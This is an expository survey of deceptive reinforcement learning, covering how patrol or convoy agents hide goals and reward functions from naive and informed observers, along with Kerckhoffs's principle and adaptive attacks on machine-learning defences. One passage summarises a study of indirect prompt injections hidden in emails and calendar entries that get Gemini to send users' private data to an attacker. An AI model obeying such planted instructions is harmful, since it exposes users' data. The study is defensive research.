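# Deceptive protection of reinforcement learning policies against observers who know the defence

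## Policies, observers and deceptive defences

Deceptive reinforcement learning is the study of agents that act in view of observers while hiding the goal they are pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns behaviour that earns high reward. An observer can try to infer the rewards from this behaviour. A deceptive agent gives up some of its reward to make that inference fail.

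Wildlife patrols are a common example. Rangers have to patrol where the animals are, so poachers who study the patrol routes can learn where to set their snares. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, use this case to motivate hiding the value that rangers attach to each part of a park. Poachers seem to react to patrols. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, fitted a statistical model to records from two Ugandan parks for 2010 to 2016, with the land divided into one-kilometre squares. More patrolling in a square went with less poaching there in the next period, while signs of poaching in neighbouring squares went with more poaching. They read the second result as poachers moving next door, though it could also arise if poaching clusters. It is less clear how much poachers see. Of 89,491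 patrol observations in one of the parks, only 111 were direct sightings of poachers, and Xu and colleagues suppose that poachers mostly notice a patrol when a snare goes missing. The theory assumes an idealised observer who records every step of every patrol.

The *agent* acts in view of others and has a *secret*, which is whatever the defence protects. The *observer* watches the agent and tries to infer the secret. A *naive* observer assumes that the agent's behaviour is honest and close to optimal. An *informed* observer knows the defence's algorithm and settings, and lacks only the secret and the agent's private random draws. Most deceptive defences come with evidence that they fool a naive observer. How much protection remains when the observer knows that the agent deceives and how it does so?

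### What behaviour reveals when nobody deceives

Nearly all of this work starts from the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a *reward function* $r(s,a)$, a starting distribution, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below one that makes later rewards count for less. For a patrol, the state could be the square where the rangers stand, the action the square they walk to next, and the reward the value of checking that next square. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *Q-value* $Q_r(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts optimally for $r$.

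The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often, with discounting, the agent visits each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

Apart from the constant factor $1-\gamma$, the policy's expected total reward is the sum of the occupancy measure's entries, each multiplied by its reward. An observer who watches for long enough can estimate the occupancy measure by counting, and can then work out the policy, since $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ on which the agent chose $a$.

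An observer can infer an agent's motives from its behaviour in two ways. In *goal recognition*, the observer has a list of candidate goals and assigns each a probability based on what the agent has done so far. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* that classical methods assume near-optimal behaviour. Under that assumption, an agent whose route would be a wasteful way to reach a bridge is probably not going there. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the observer has no list of goals and tries to infer the reward function itself, usually from many demonstrations.

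Even without deception, IRL is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor exactly. If the agent is simply optimal, the observer can still rule out very little. A constant reward, for example, makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. They get a more precise result for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Such an agent favours better actions but leaves some probability on all of them. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function is a table of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves $n$ numbers undetermined,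 one for each state.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, writes the free part out. Take any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward by

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')].$$

For the patrol, this is a bonus for standing in a square, offset by a discounted penalty for stepping into it. Along any route the bonuses and penalties cancel, except for the bonus in the starting square, which the rangers cannot change. Every policy's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, so the agent behaves as before. For agents with the entropy bonus, only changes of this kind leave behaviour the same, a result Kang credits to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar.

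This ambiguity is an unreliable defence. All the rewards in the family rank policies in the same order, so the observer still learns what the agent prefers to do. A little outside knowledge can also remove most of the ambiguity. Kang shows that if the observer knows the reward depends only on the state, and the effects of actions on the agent's state meet a certain condition, the observer can determine the reward up to an additive constant. A poacher who assumes that rangers value places rather than particular moves may be in about that position. An observer who watches the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can also determine the reward up to a constant.

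A second difficulty, more useful to a deceiver, is that an IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the policy follows from the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that this is usually some form of noisy optimality. Skalse and Abate are concerned that the inferred rewards may be wrong because real people do not fit such models, whereas a deceptive agent violates the assumption on purpose.

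### Three secrets and two ways to hide them

The secret can be a goal, a reward function or a policy, and protecting one does not automatically protect the others. Someone planning to ambush a convoy wants its goal, which is the destination. The ambusher may have a handful of plausible destinations and a single journey to judge by, and the answer is useless once the convoy has arrived. A poacher wants the rangers' reward function, because it would show the value of places they seldom reach and help to predict how they would patrol if the park changed. A competitor who wants a system that does the same job needs only the policy. Imitation learning, which fits a policy directly to recorded behaviour, can produce an excellent copy while the reward function stays unknown.

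This literature borrows its classification of deception from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, two writers on military strategy. They divided deception into *dissimulation*, which hides the truth, and *simulation*, which shows something false. Rangers who dissimulate might choose routes that make sense for several different distributions of animals, or add randomness to their rounds. Rangers who simulate might spend hours in an empty valley where they are easily seen. Bell and Whaley expected real plans to combine the two, and in practice they are often hard to separate. For example, a driver who drifts towards a second destination to keep it plausible is hiding the first and, to some extent, advertising the second.

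### The ambiguity model

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *ambiguity model*, a dissimulation method that later work still uses as a baseline. In the paper's example, an escort driver in Paris with three possible destinations takes a road that makes indifferent progress towards all three.

The agent starts with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, one real and the others bogus. The observer knows the set but does not know which member is real. The agent learns a Q-function for every candidate, so that it can judge any action from the point of view of any goal. It then scores its own trajectory so far, the sequence $\vec{o}$ of states and actions that the observer has seen, against each candidate $r_i$:

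$$\Delta_{r_i}(\vec o) = \sum_{(s,a)\in \vec o}\Big(Q_{r_i}(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_{r_i}(s,a')\Big).$$

Each term compares the agent's action with the best one available for that candidate. A trajectory that is optimal for $r_i$ scores zero, and each suboptimal step lowers the score.

From these scores the agent computes the belief that it attributes to the observer. It uses a Boltzmann distribution, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them:

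$$P(r_i \mid \vec o) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\Delta_{r_i}(\vec o)\big)\,P(r_i),$$

where $P(r_i)$ is the observer's prior. Suppose there are two destinations, equally likely at the start, and the route so far is perfect for the first but has wasted two units of reward for the second. The scores are 0 and −2, and the observer gives the first destination a probability of about 0.88. The entropy of that belief is 0.53 bits. If the agent had instead wasted one unit with respect to each, the belief would be an even split, with an entropy of one bit, the most that two options allow.

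Wasting ten units on each would give the same even split, because only the differences between scores matter. This imagined observer therefore doesn't consider why anyone would walk so wastefully.

At each step the agent chooses the action that leaves the attributed belief as uncertain as possible:

$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a\in A^+} H(b^a), \qquad H(b) = \sum_i b_i \log_2 \frac{1}{b_i}.$$

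Here $b^a$ is the belief that the observer would hold after also seeing action $a$, $b_i$ is the probability that a belief $b$ gives to candidate $r_i$, and $H$ is the entropy. The set $A^+$ contains only actions that do not reduce the agent's progress towards the *real* reward, which stops it from wandering indefinitely. Liu and colleagues also prune the candidates. When an action would move the agent away from a bogus goal by more than a set threshold, that goal drops out of the entropy calculation, though it can return later. In their example, the agent zigzags without pruning because it tries to keep every destination plausible, whereas with pruning it drops one decoy at each of three successive turns and then heads for the real goal.

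A second method in the same work, the *irrationality model*, gives a weight $\alpha$ to behaviour that is poor for every candidate and the remaining weight to the real Q-value. With a high $\alpha$ the agent wanders, sometimes into a corner it would not visit for any goal.

### How well the ambiguity model hides a goal

Liu and colleagues compared both methods with an honest agent on 40 path-planning layouts and 10 Pacman maps. A naive goal-recognition algorithm served as the observer and estimated how likely each goal was after every tenth of the path. In all settings, the real goal became easier to identify as the path went on, but this happened more slowly with the deceptive agents.

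Their main measure is the probability of the most likely bogus goal minus that of the real one, averaged over the path. A positive score means that a bogus goal is ahead on average. The honest agent scored −0.24 and the ambiguity model −0.16. The irrationality model scored −0.13 with $\alpha = 0.3$ and −0.009 at a stronger setting, given as 0.5 in the description of the design and 0.6 in the results. All four scores are negative, so on average the naive observer still thought the real goal more likely than any bogus one. The ambiguity model cut that lead by about a third compared with the honest agent. This difference was significant at $p = 0.04$, but would not be after a standard correction for the three comparisons they ran. The irrationality model deceived more, but its paths were sometimes more than four times the honest length. The ambiguity model reached its destination in fewer steps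 than either version of the irrationality model.

They then tested the agents on human observers. The 69 participants, recruited online, each saw 38 partial paths, drawn at random from a pool of 480 and cut off after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the journey, and estimated how likely each destination was. They knew that the agent might try to hide its destination. After a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance. The deceptive agents fooled them more when there were five possible destinations than when there were three. With three destinations and three quarters of the path in view, participants were more accurate on the ambiguity model than on the honest agent, by less than three percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to noise, but even so, the ambiguity model was no better than the honest agent at hiding its destination by that stage.

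The honest agent also misled people early on. Participants tended to rate a wrong destination above the right one, presumably because they expected a decoy and discounted the obvious reading. Suspicion can make observers less accurate when they do not know what form the deception takes, and nobody had shown these participants the algorithm. They earned a flat four dollars for about eleven and a half minutes of work and were less accurate than the naive algorithm even on honest paths, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what a motivated expert would miss.

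### Learning to deceive without a map

The ambiguity model depends on accurate Q-values. Liu and colleagues could calculate them on the path-planning maps because they knew how every action changed the state. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, Lewis and Miller (2023) tested the method where the agent lacks this knowledge and must learn by trial and error, and found that it performed badly. The original procedure trains a separate, honest learner for each candidate reward, and each learner explores the direct routes to its own goal. The deceptive path runs between those routes, through states that none of the learners has visited much, so the Q-values there are poor. The agent then takes steps that neither deceive nor make progress.

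Their replacement, the *deceptive exploration ambiguity model* (DEAM), trains all the learners together and lets the deceptive policy choose the actions during training. The learners therefore explore where the final path will go, and each one learns from every step. DEAM chooses actions more randomly early in training so that a learner with inflated Q-values does not dominate the choice of actions. It also works with continuous actions, such as a speed and a heading. DEAM reached the real goal at about 1.1 times the cost of the best path, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model trained without a map, and it hid the goal about as well as the version with full knowledge of the environment.

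Fooling a recogniser is only useful if the observer then makes a worse decision. Lewis and Miller tested this with a simulated pirate who heads for whichever goal looks most likely and tries to catch the agent there. On the maps with discrete moves, the pirate caught the honest agent in 64.5 per cent of trials, DEAM in 54.0 per cent, and the ambiguity model trained without a map in 79.5 per cent. Some of DEAM's detours lowered the pirate's confidence in the real goal without changing its best guess, so they added steps without any benefit. Others sent the pirate after a decoy that lay on the way to the real goal.

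### The observer inside the defence

The Boltzmann belief in Liu and colleagues' two methods is a model of an observer who judges routes by their efficiency and does not suspect deception. The agent chooses every step to keep that observer uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the methods as having no explicit model of the observer.

Lewis and Miller argue that ambiguity should still hold up against any observer, since no recognition system can distinguish two rewards from an action that serves both equally well. This would be right if the agent behaved identically whichever reward was real. But the set $A^+$ admits only actions that keep up with the real reward, so a different real reward will generally produce a different path. The ambiguity model also chooses each action by taking a maximum, with no private randomness. An observer with a copy of the algorithm and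 the same Q-functions could therefore compute the path for each candidate reward in advance and see which one the agent follows. The observer learns nothing while the paths coincide, but a single step may be enough to identify the real reward once they diverge.

Almost every deceptive defence first fixes an observer, usually a naive one, and then optimises the agent's behaviour against that observer. Liu and colleagues note that optimising against an observer's beliefs gives the best policy only if the agent's model of the observer is correct, which they think is unlikely. Lewis and Miller list the naive observer among the limitations of their study. Cao and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most deceptive planners still assume an observer who never learns, and they found that existing methods degrade badly when the same observer watches repeatedly.

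## What an observer can know about the defence

Observers range from naive to informed, with several stages in between, and a defence can work at one stage and fail at the next. Suppose a convoy is heading for a north bridge or a south bridge, with equal probability. An honest convoy would set off towards its real destination, but this one feints with probability 0.8 on each journey by setting off towards the wrong bridge. An ambusher sees it leave to the south.

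| What the ambusher knows | What the ambusher lacks | Probability they give to the north bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about deception | Any reason to doubt what they see | 0 |
| Deception is possible | Its form | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| The convoy sometimes feints | How often | 0.5, if every frequency seems equally likely |
| It feints 80 per cent of the time | The destination and today's random draw | 0.8 |
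| All of that, and where past convoys went | The destination and today's random draw | 0.8, adjusted for how often convoys use each bridge |

An ambusher who suspects a trick but doesn't know which kind has to guess, as the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment did.

An ambusher who lacks the other information gains the most from past destinations. After a few dozen journeys, they could estimate by counting how often the convoy feints, even if nobody had told them that it does. An ambusher who already knows the frequency gains only a better idea of which bridge convoys prefer.

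More generally, let $g$ be the secret, $o$ the behaviour and $\theta$ the defence's settings. An observer who knows the algorithm but not its settings should believe

$$P(g \mid o) \;\propto\; P(g)\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,P(o \mid g,\theta),$$

where $P(\theta)$ is how plausible the observer finds each combination of settings. The last factor is the probability that the defence produces this behaviour, averaged over the agent's private random draws. For an observer who knows the settings, the sum shrinks to a single term. A naive observer uses a model of honest behaviour in place of that last factor, and so gets the wrong answer from a correct application of Bayes' rule.

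The ambiguity model's settings include the candidate reward functions, the threshold for pruning them and the prior that the agent attributes to the observer. Some settings describe the observer in more detail. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) uses a model in which the observer expects the agent to take a nearly optimal path to its goal. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much inefficiency the observer expects. An informed observer knows the value of $\alpha$ that the agent chose and can work out what the agent thinks the observer believes.

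The stages do not always come in this order. Liu and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the full list of candidate goals, which is one of the defence's settings, but does not suspect any deception.

### What a defence may keep secret

Cryptographers usually plan for an enemy who knows everything about a system except the key. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) traces this idea, known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*, to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who advised in 1883 that a military cipher system should not need secrecy and that its theft by the enemy should cause no trouble. The opposite approach, *security by obscurity*, relies on the enemy not knowing how the system works.

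Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They allow the defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can efficiently replace it after a leak and an attacker can learn nothing about it by querying the system. The system may draw fresh randomness each time it runs, as long as the attacker is allowed to know the distribution. Adding the same secret random vector to every output is not acceptable, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

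The convoy's random draw meets both conditions. Knowing yesterday's draw doesn't help an observer predict today's, and the convoy can always draw again. Drawing one decoy at the start of the year and using it on every journey would be closer to the fixed vector. Once the observer had learned a few true destinations, the decoy would be easy to identify.

An unpublished algorithm is hard to replace, because someone has to design, train and test another one. It is also hard to keep secret from an observer who watches often, since every journey is a sample of its output.

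An agent can change settings such as a threshold in seconds, but an observer may be able to estimate roughly how much reward it is willing to give up from the size of its detours. Changing the list of candidate goals is riskier. If the agent replaces the bogus goals every day and keeps the real one, an observer who can work out each day's list can find the real goal by looking for the one that appears on all of them.

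In cryptographic terms, the reward function is the message and the random draws are the key. An owner can replace a leaked key, but rangers cannot move the animals once poachers have worked out where they are. A legitimate key does not guarantee a good cipher. The convoy's random draw meets Carlini and colleagues' criteria for a key, but the informed ambusher still answers correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the convoy feinted on exactly half of all journeys, the same ambusher could do no better than guess.

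### The record of adaptive attacks

Machine learning researchers learned to take informed attackers seriously from *adversarial examples*. These are inputs, such as images, with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers usually find the changes by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the classifier's error.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year by the machine learning conference ICLR. The papers claimed that these defences would withstand attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which stopped standard attacks from finding harmful inputs but did not remove those inputs. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits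 each paper had set for the attacker.

The attack depended on how the defence obstructed the gradient. Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, so the attack ran the real step forwards but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Other defences altered the input at random, and the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. Others passed the input through a long loop of computation that made the gradient vanish or explode, and the attack used a change of variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

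Without the extra training that some designers had added, four of the seven defences fell to zero accuracy under attack. Two others kept accuracies of 5 and 9 per cent, and the seventh, which was partially broken, kept 55 per cent. The two defences that did not depend on spoiled gradients both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and kept 47 and 15 per cent.

The attacker in this work knew the defence and the distribution of its random draws, but not the draws themselves. An informed observer knows almost exactly the same things.

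Carlini and colleagues concluded that designers should test a defence with *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker builds after the defence is fixed, knowing how it works. They consider tests against other attacks necessary but "of very limited utility", and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, such as a naive observer. But they also insist that an attack should stay within the designers' stated assumptions. If the designers claim only to fool a naive observer, an informed observer's success does not refute that claim, though it does show that the claim is narrow.

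In a more recent example from Google DeepMind, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that hide instructions in an email or calendar entry to make a language model send the user's private data to the attacker. They trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such instructions and first tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time against the old model and 18 per cent against the new one. Shi and colleagues then developed attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, and one of these succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time in a calendar scenario. The two tests used different prompts, so the figures for Gemini 2.5 are not directly comparable, but Shi and colleagues write that without the second test they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

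Adaptive attacks did not always succeed. In an email scenario, the same attack method succeeded 53.6 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 99.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0. In the calendar scenario, a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information limited the method's success rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8 per cent, even after the attack was adapted to the warning.

Shi and colleagues also compared adaptive and non-adaptive versions of three attacks on eight defences. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 cases. It should have done so in all 24, since an attacker who knows the defence can always ignore that knowledge and use the non-adaptive attack. Shi and colleagues suspect that in the other eight cases the defence gave the attacker's search a poor signal but was still vulnerable to a better search. Carlini and colleagues treat such results as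 a sign that the attack needs fixing.

Given the same recorded paths, a well-built informed observer should on average be at least as accurate as a naive one. If it is clearly less accurate, the experimenters have probably built a bad observer, and its lower accuracy is not evidence that the defence works.

### Watching and probing

The attackers in these studies had an advantage over many observers because they could choose the inputs. The attack that reached 94.6 per cent used 2,160 queries to Gemini. A poacher cannot make rangers repeat a patrol with the elephants in a different place, and an ambusher may see only one convoy. A competitor copying a policy through a public interface is much closer to the attackers in these studies, since it can choose the situations in which the policy has to act.

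Knowing the algorithm makes up for some of this. An informed observer can run a private copy of the defence as often as they like, trying each candidate secret, and compare the results with what the real agent did. But they can't learn more from the real agent than its behaviour reveals, so if two secrets lead to identical behaviour, no amount of computing will tell them apart. The classifiers had no such protection, because harmful inputs existed and a good enough search could find them.

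The failures of 2018 are a good reason to distrust a defence that has been tested only against naive observers, though they do not imply that deceptive policies will fail in the same proportion. They also provide a method for testing a defence properly, which is to fix the defence, give someone the code and settings, and ask them to recover the secret. Researchers have begun to run deception-aware tests on reward hiding, and adaptive distillation is the equivalent test for defences against copying.

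### When hiding the method helps

Some writers think the hostility to obscurity goes too far. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft, the law professor Peter Swire uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser but much less well once a trespasser has survived it or told others where it is. Swire therefore asks how closely each attack resembles a first attack, which depends on whether attackers return, learn from their attempts and share what they learn. He also asks whether openness would lead anyone to improve the defence, because publishing a flaw that nobody can repair only helps the attackers.

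By these criteria, a convoy that makes one journey past strangers has good reason to keep its method secret, while rangers who patrol the same park for years, watched by poachers who talk to one another, have much less to gain from secrecy. The value of secrecy also depends on whether the observer discovers the mistake. Swire contrasts the pit, which is revealed when someone falls in, with a hidden camera, which an intruder may never notice. Similarly, an ambusher who waits at the wrong bridge soon learns that something went wrong, but a poacher who underestimates the value of a distant valley may never find out.

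Swire's remedy for repeated attacks is to fill in the old pits and dig new ones at random, so that every attack is again a first attack. This closely resembles Carlini and colleagues' replaceable secret. They disagree about whether to publish the method, but both would advise the convoy to randomise.

Pavlovic (2011) makes a more theoretical argument in *Gaming security by obscurity*, using game theory's distinction between a player's private information, such as a hand of cards, and the player's *type*, which covers preferences and habits. Pavlovic treats a cryptographic key as private information and the algorithm as part of the type. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, security is then a game in which everyone's type is public. Pavlovic replies that real opponents gain by studying each other's types and disguising their own. A child-proof lock, for instance, has no key and works only because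 toddlers do not understand the mechanism.

Pavlovic concedes that skilled attackers can usually reconstruct a hidden program, so his main argument does not depend on hiding it. An attacker who can read the code still has to invent an attack, which can be hard. He imagines a system that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believed in 2011 but none had proved. An attack on the system probably exists, but finding it would take extraordinary ingenuity. He hopes for systems that are easy to design but hard to devise attacks against, though he only sketches the theory.

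This argument does little to support the ambiguity model, because an observer needs no ingenuity to compare the model's paths for the candidate goals. A defence with a continuous range of possible reward functions could be harder to invert, but an observer could still simulate and compare. The need for ingenuity is also becoming less of an obstacle for attackers. Park and Park note that AI tools have made finding vulnerabilities much more efficient and opened it to more people.

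Park and Park's own contribution is a game-theoretic model of why obscurity backfires. In its simplest version, two hackers each choose between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and a closed one, which costs $k$. Each hacker is either good and reports flaws for repair, or bad and exploits them. A flaw is worth $V_G$ to a good hacker and a larger amount $V_B$ to a bad one. Skill improves the chance of finding the flaw first, and both types have the same distribution of skill. A hacker of type $e$ prefers the closed system when

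$$V_e\,(p_C - p_O) > k,$$

where $p_C$ and $p_O$ are that hacker's chances of being first in the closed and the open system.

Since $V_B$ is larger than $V_G$, some bad hackers will accept the cost of examining the closed system when equally skilled good hackers will not. Obscurity therefore deters good hackers first. Park and Park prove that in equilibrium, where no hacker would gain by changing plans, someone who finds a flaw in the closed system is more likely to be bad than someone who finds one in the open system. The proof requires $V_B \ge 2k$. If examining the closed system costs more than this condition allows, obscurity may work by deterring both hackers.

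If there are enough hackers, and very strong motivation is rarer among the good ones than the bad ones, the closed system is also more likely overall to be compromised by a bad hacker. Assuming that one hacker in five is bad, Park and Park calculate that an average of between 6 and 4,303 hackers would be enough, depending on the other parameters. The largest number applies when good and bad hackers have almost the same motivation. The proof also requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. It fails if everyone has even a small cost, although Park and Park argue that the conclusion should usually still hold in practice.

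In this model, openness helps because good hackers find flaws first and someone then repairs them. Published deception methods have people in that role, such as Lewis and Miller, who developed DEAM to fix a weakness in the ambiguity model. Probably only an ambusher would bother to study a convoy's private scheme, so under this model the convoy has no reason to announce it. Even for a published method, a repair protects only future secrets, because an observer keeps whatever they have already inferred from past behaviour.

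## How a randomised policy still reveals its reward

An agent that wants to be hard to read can act at random, but complete randomness earns little reward. In *maximum-entropy intentional randomisation* (MEIR), the agent sets a minimum expected reward and acts as randomly as that minimum allows. Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006) introduced the method in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, for cases such as a drone that monitors a humanitarian crisis and has enemies who want to know where it will fly next. They assumed that these enemies already knew the drone's policy, through long observation or espionage, and tried to make its next action hard to predict even so.

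Formally, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathcal{H}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\ \ge\ E_{\min},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $E_{\min}$ is the minimum. The minimum can lie anywhere between the reward of choosing uniformly at random and the most that any policy can earn. $\mathcal{H}$ is the *causal entropy*, which adds up the entropy of the agent's choice in each state it passes through and discounts later choices. It leaves out the randomness of the environment. As *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, an agent that counted this randomness too would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

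A policy that hides the next action well can still reveal the reward. Chirra and colleagues asked whether MEIR also keeps the reward function private. They describe MEIR as designed for that purpose, but the 2006 paper, which shares an author with theirs, is about hiding the next action.

### Three places to patrol

Suppose rangers choose one of three places every morning: a waterhole worth 1, a ridge worth 0.5 or a quarry worth 0. Today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's, so the problem has a single state. Under MEIR, the probability of choosing each place is proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$, where $r$ is its reward and $\lambda$ is a scale that gets smaller as the minimum $E_{\min}$ is lowered.

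| | Scale 1 | Scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the waterhole | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Probability of the ridge | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Probability of the quarry | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Average reward | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Log-ratio, waterhole to quarry | 1 | 0.2 |
| Log-ratio, ridge to quarry | 0.5 | 0.1 |

At scale 0.2, a poacher who guesses the waterhole every morning is right only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing at random, so MEIR serves its original purpose well.

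Each log-ratio is the logarithm of one place's probability divided by another's, and it equals the scale times the difference in their rewards. At both scales, the waterhole's log-ratio is twice the ridge's, so a poacher who knows the probabilities can still tell that the ridge's value is halfway between the other two. The poacher therefore learns more than the order of the places, and can work out, for example, that the rangers would do better by splitting their mornings 60 to 40 between the waterhole and the quarry than by always going to the ridge.

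Poachers have to estimate the probabilities by counting, and randomness slows them down. They would need to watch for about 80 mornings at scale 1, and about 2,300 (more than six years) at scale 0.2, before the waterhole's lead over the ridge reached two standard errors. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, find more generally that an observer needs roughly 25 times as many observations for the same accuracy when the scale is five times smaller. They also prove that no estimation method can avoid this increase for a broad class of smooth reward functions.

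So the rangers can gain time, but they give up a lot of reward to do it. Patrolling at random would earn them 0.5 on average, and always going to the waterhole would earn 1. At scale 0.2, they keep only about 7 per cent of that difference.

With no defence, the rangers would go to the waterhole every morning. Poachers would know the best place, but would learn nothing about whether the ridge is worth more than the quarry. By randomising, the rangers reveal more about their reward function than they would by acting optimally. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result that an observer who sees only which actions are optimal cannot be sure of recovering how the reward function ranks all the other policies.

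### Why the ranking survives

In environments with many states, an action also affects which states come next, so the observer can no longer read rewards directly from log-ratios. Chirra and colleagues prove that an observer who has the agent's true occupancy measure and uses *maximum causal entropy IRL*, a standard method, still recovers a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the real one. This holds for any minimum reward above that of random behaviour.

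The proof starts by turning the agent's constraint into a price. Let $\lambda$ be the price of reward in units of entropy, and consider

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - E_{\min}\big).$$

Because the entropy is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure and the constraints are linear, a standard result in optimisation gives a multiplier $\lambda^*$ for which the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\lambda^* r] + \mathcal{H}(\pi)$ also solves the original problem. This is *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, applied to the real reward multiplied by $\lambda^*$. The required minimum reward $E_{\min}$ affects only the value of $\lambda^*$, which is positive because random behaviour, the best policy if $\lambda^*$ were zero, earns less than $E_{\min}$.

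Chirra and colleagues allow $E_{\min}$ to equal the highest possible reward, but the argument fails in that case because the agent would have to avoid every suboptimal action completely, and no finite weight on reward achieves that.

The observer uses maximum causal entropy IRL to look for a reward function $\tilde r$ under which the observed behaviour is optimal when entropy earns a bonus. If the observer has the true occupancy measure, the fit is exact, so the same policy solves the maximum-entropy reinforcement learning problem for both the agent's reward $\lambda^* r$ and the observer's reward $\tilde r$.

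It remains to show that two such reward functions must rank all policies alike. Chirra and colleagues derive this from a theorem by Skalse and Abate, but a formula in Belomestny and colleagues gives a shorter route. With an entropy bonus of weight one, the reward functions that lead to a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) + f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s')],$$

where $f$ can be any function of the state, apart from technical conditions. Both $\lambda^* r$ and $\tilde r$ have this form with the same $\pi$, so they can differ only in $f$. The terms in $f$ are the cancelling bonuses and penalties from Kang's formula, which shift every policy's total by the same amount. For every policy $\pi'$, therefore,

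$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\tilde r] = \lambda^*\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] + c,$$

with the same constant $c$ throughout. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant cannot change the order.

### What the observer has to get right

The observer needs the right behavioural model but does not need to know $E_{\min}$. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who uses the causal entropy model still recovers the right ranking even with the wrong weight for the entropy bonus. They also show that this robustness does not extend to any other error about how the agent chooses its actions. A poacher who has never heard of MEIR and assumes the rangers are somewhat careless optimisers gets only the weight wrong, and so still recovers the right ranking.

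This suggests that the rangers should randomise in some other way, and Paruchuri and colleagues offer one. The entropy is concave, but they believed it was neither convex nor concave, which would have made the exact problem hard to solve. They therefore also proposed faster approximations, one of which mixes the occupancy measure of the optimal policy with that of random behaviour, in whatever proportion meets the minimum.

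For the three places and an average reward of 0.66, the mixture visits the waterhole with probability 0.55 and the other two with probability 0.23 each. Its entropy is 1.45 bits, slightly less than MEIR's 1.47 bits, but in this example it protects more of the rangers' reward function. Poachers can still see that the waterhole is best, but however long they watch, they cannot tell whether the ridge or the quarry is worth more, even if they know exactly how the rangers randomise. The standard IRL method would wrongly conclude that the two are equally valuable.

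The observer must also know how actions change the state and how strongly the agent discounts later rewards. If the observer is wrong about either, the guarantee no longer holds. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the resulting error from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically. It shows that any mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, gives an error of around 0.5 for some reward functions, so the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the real one.

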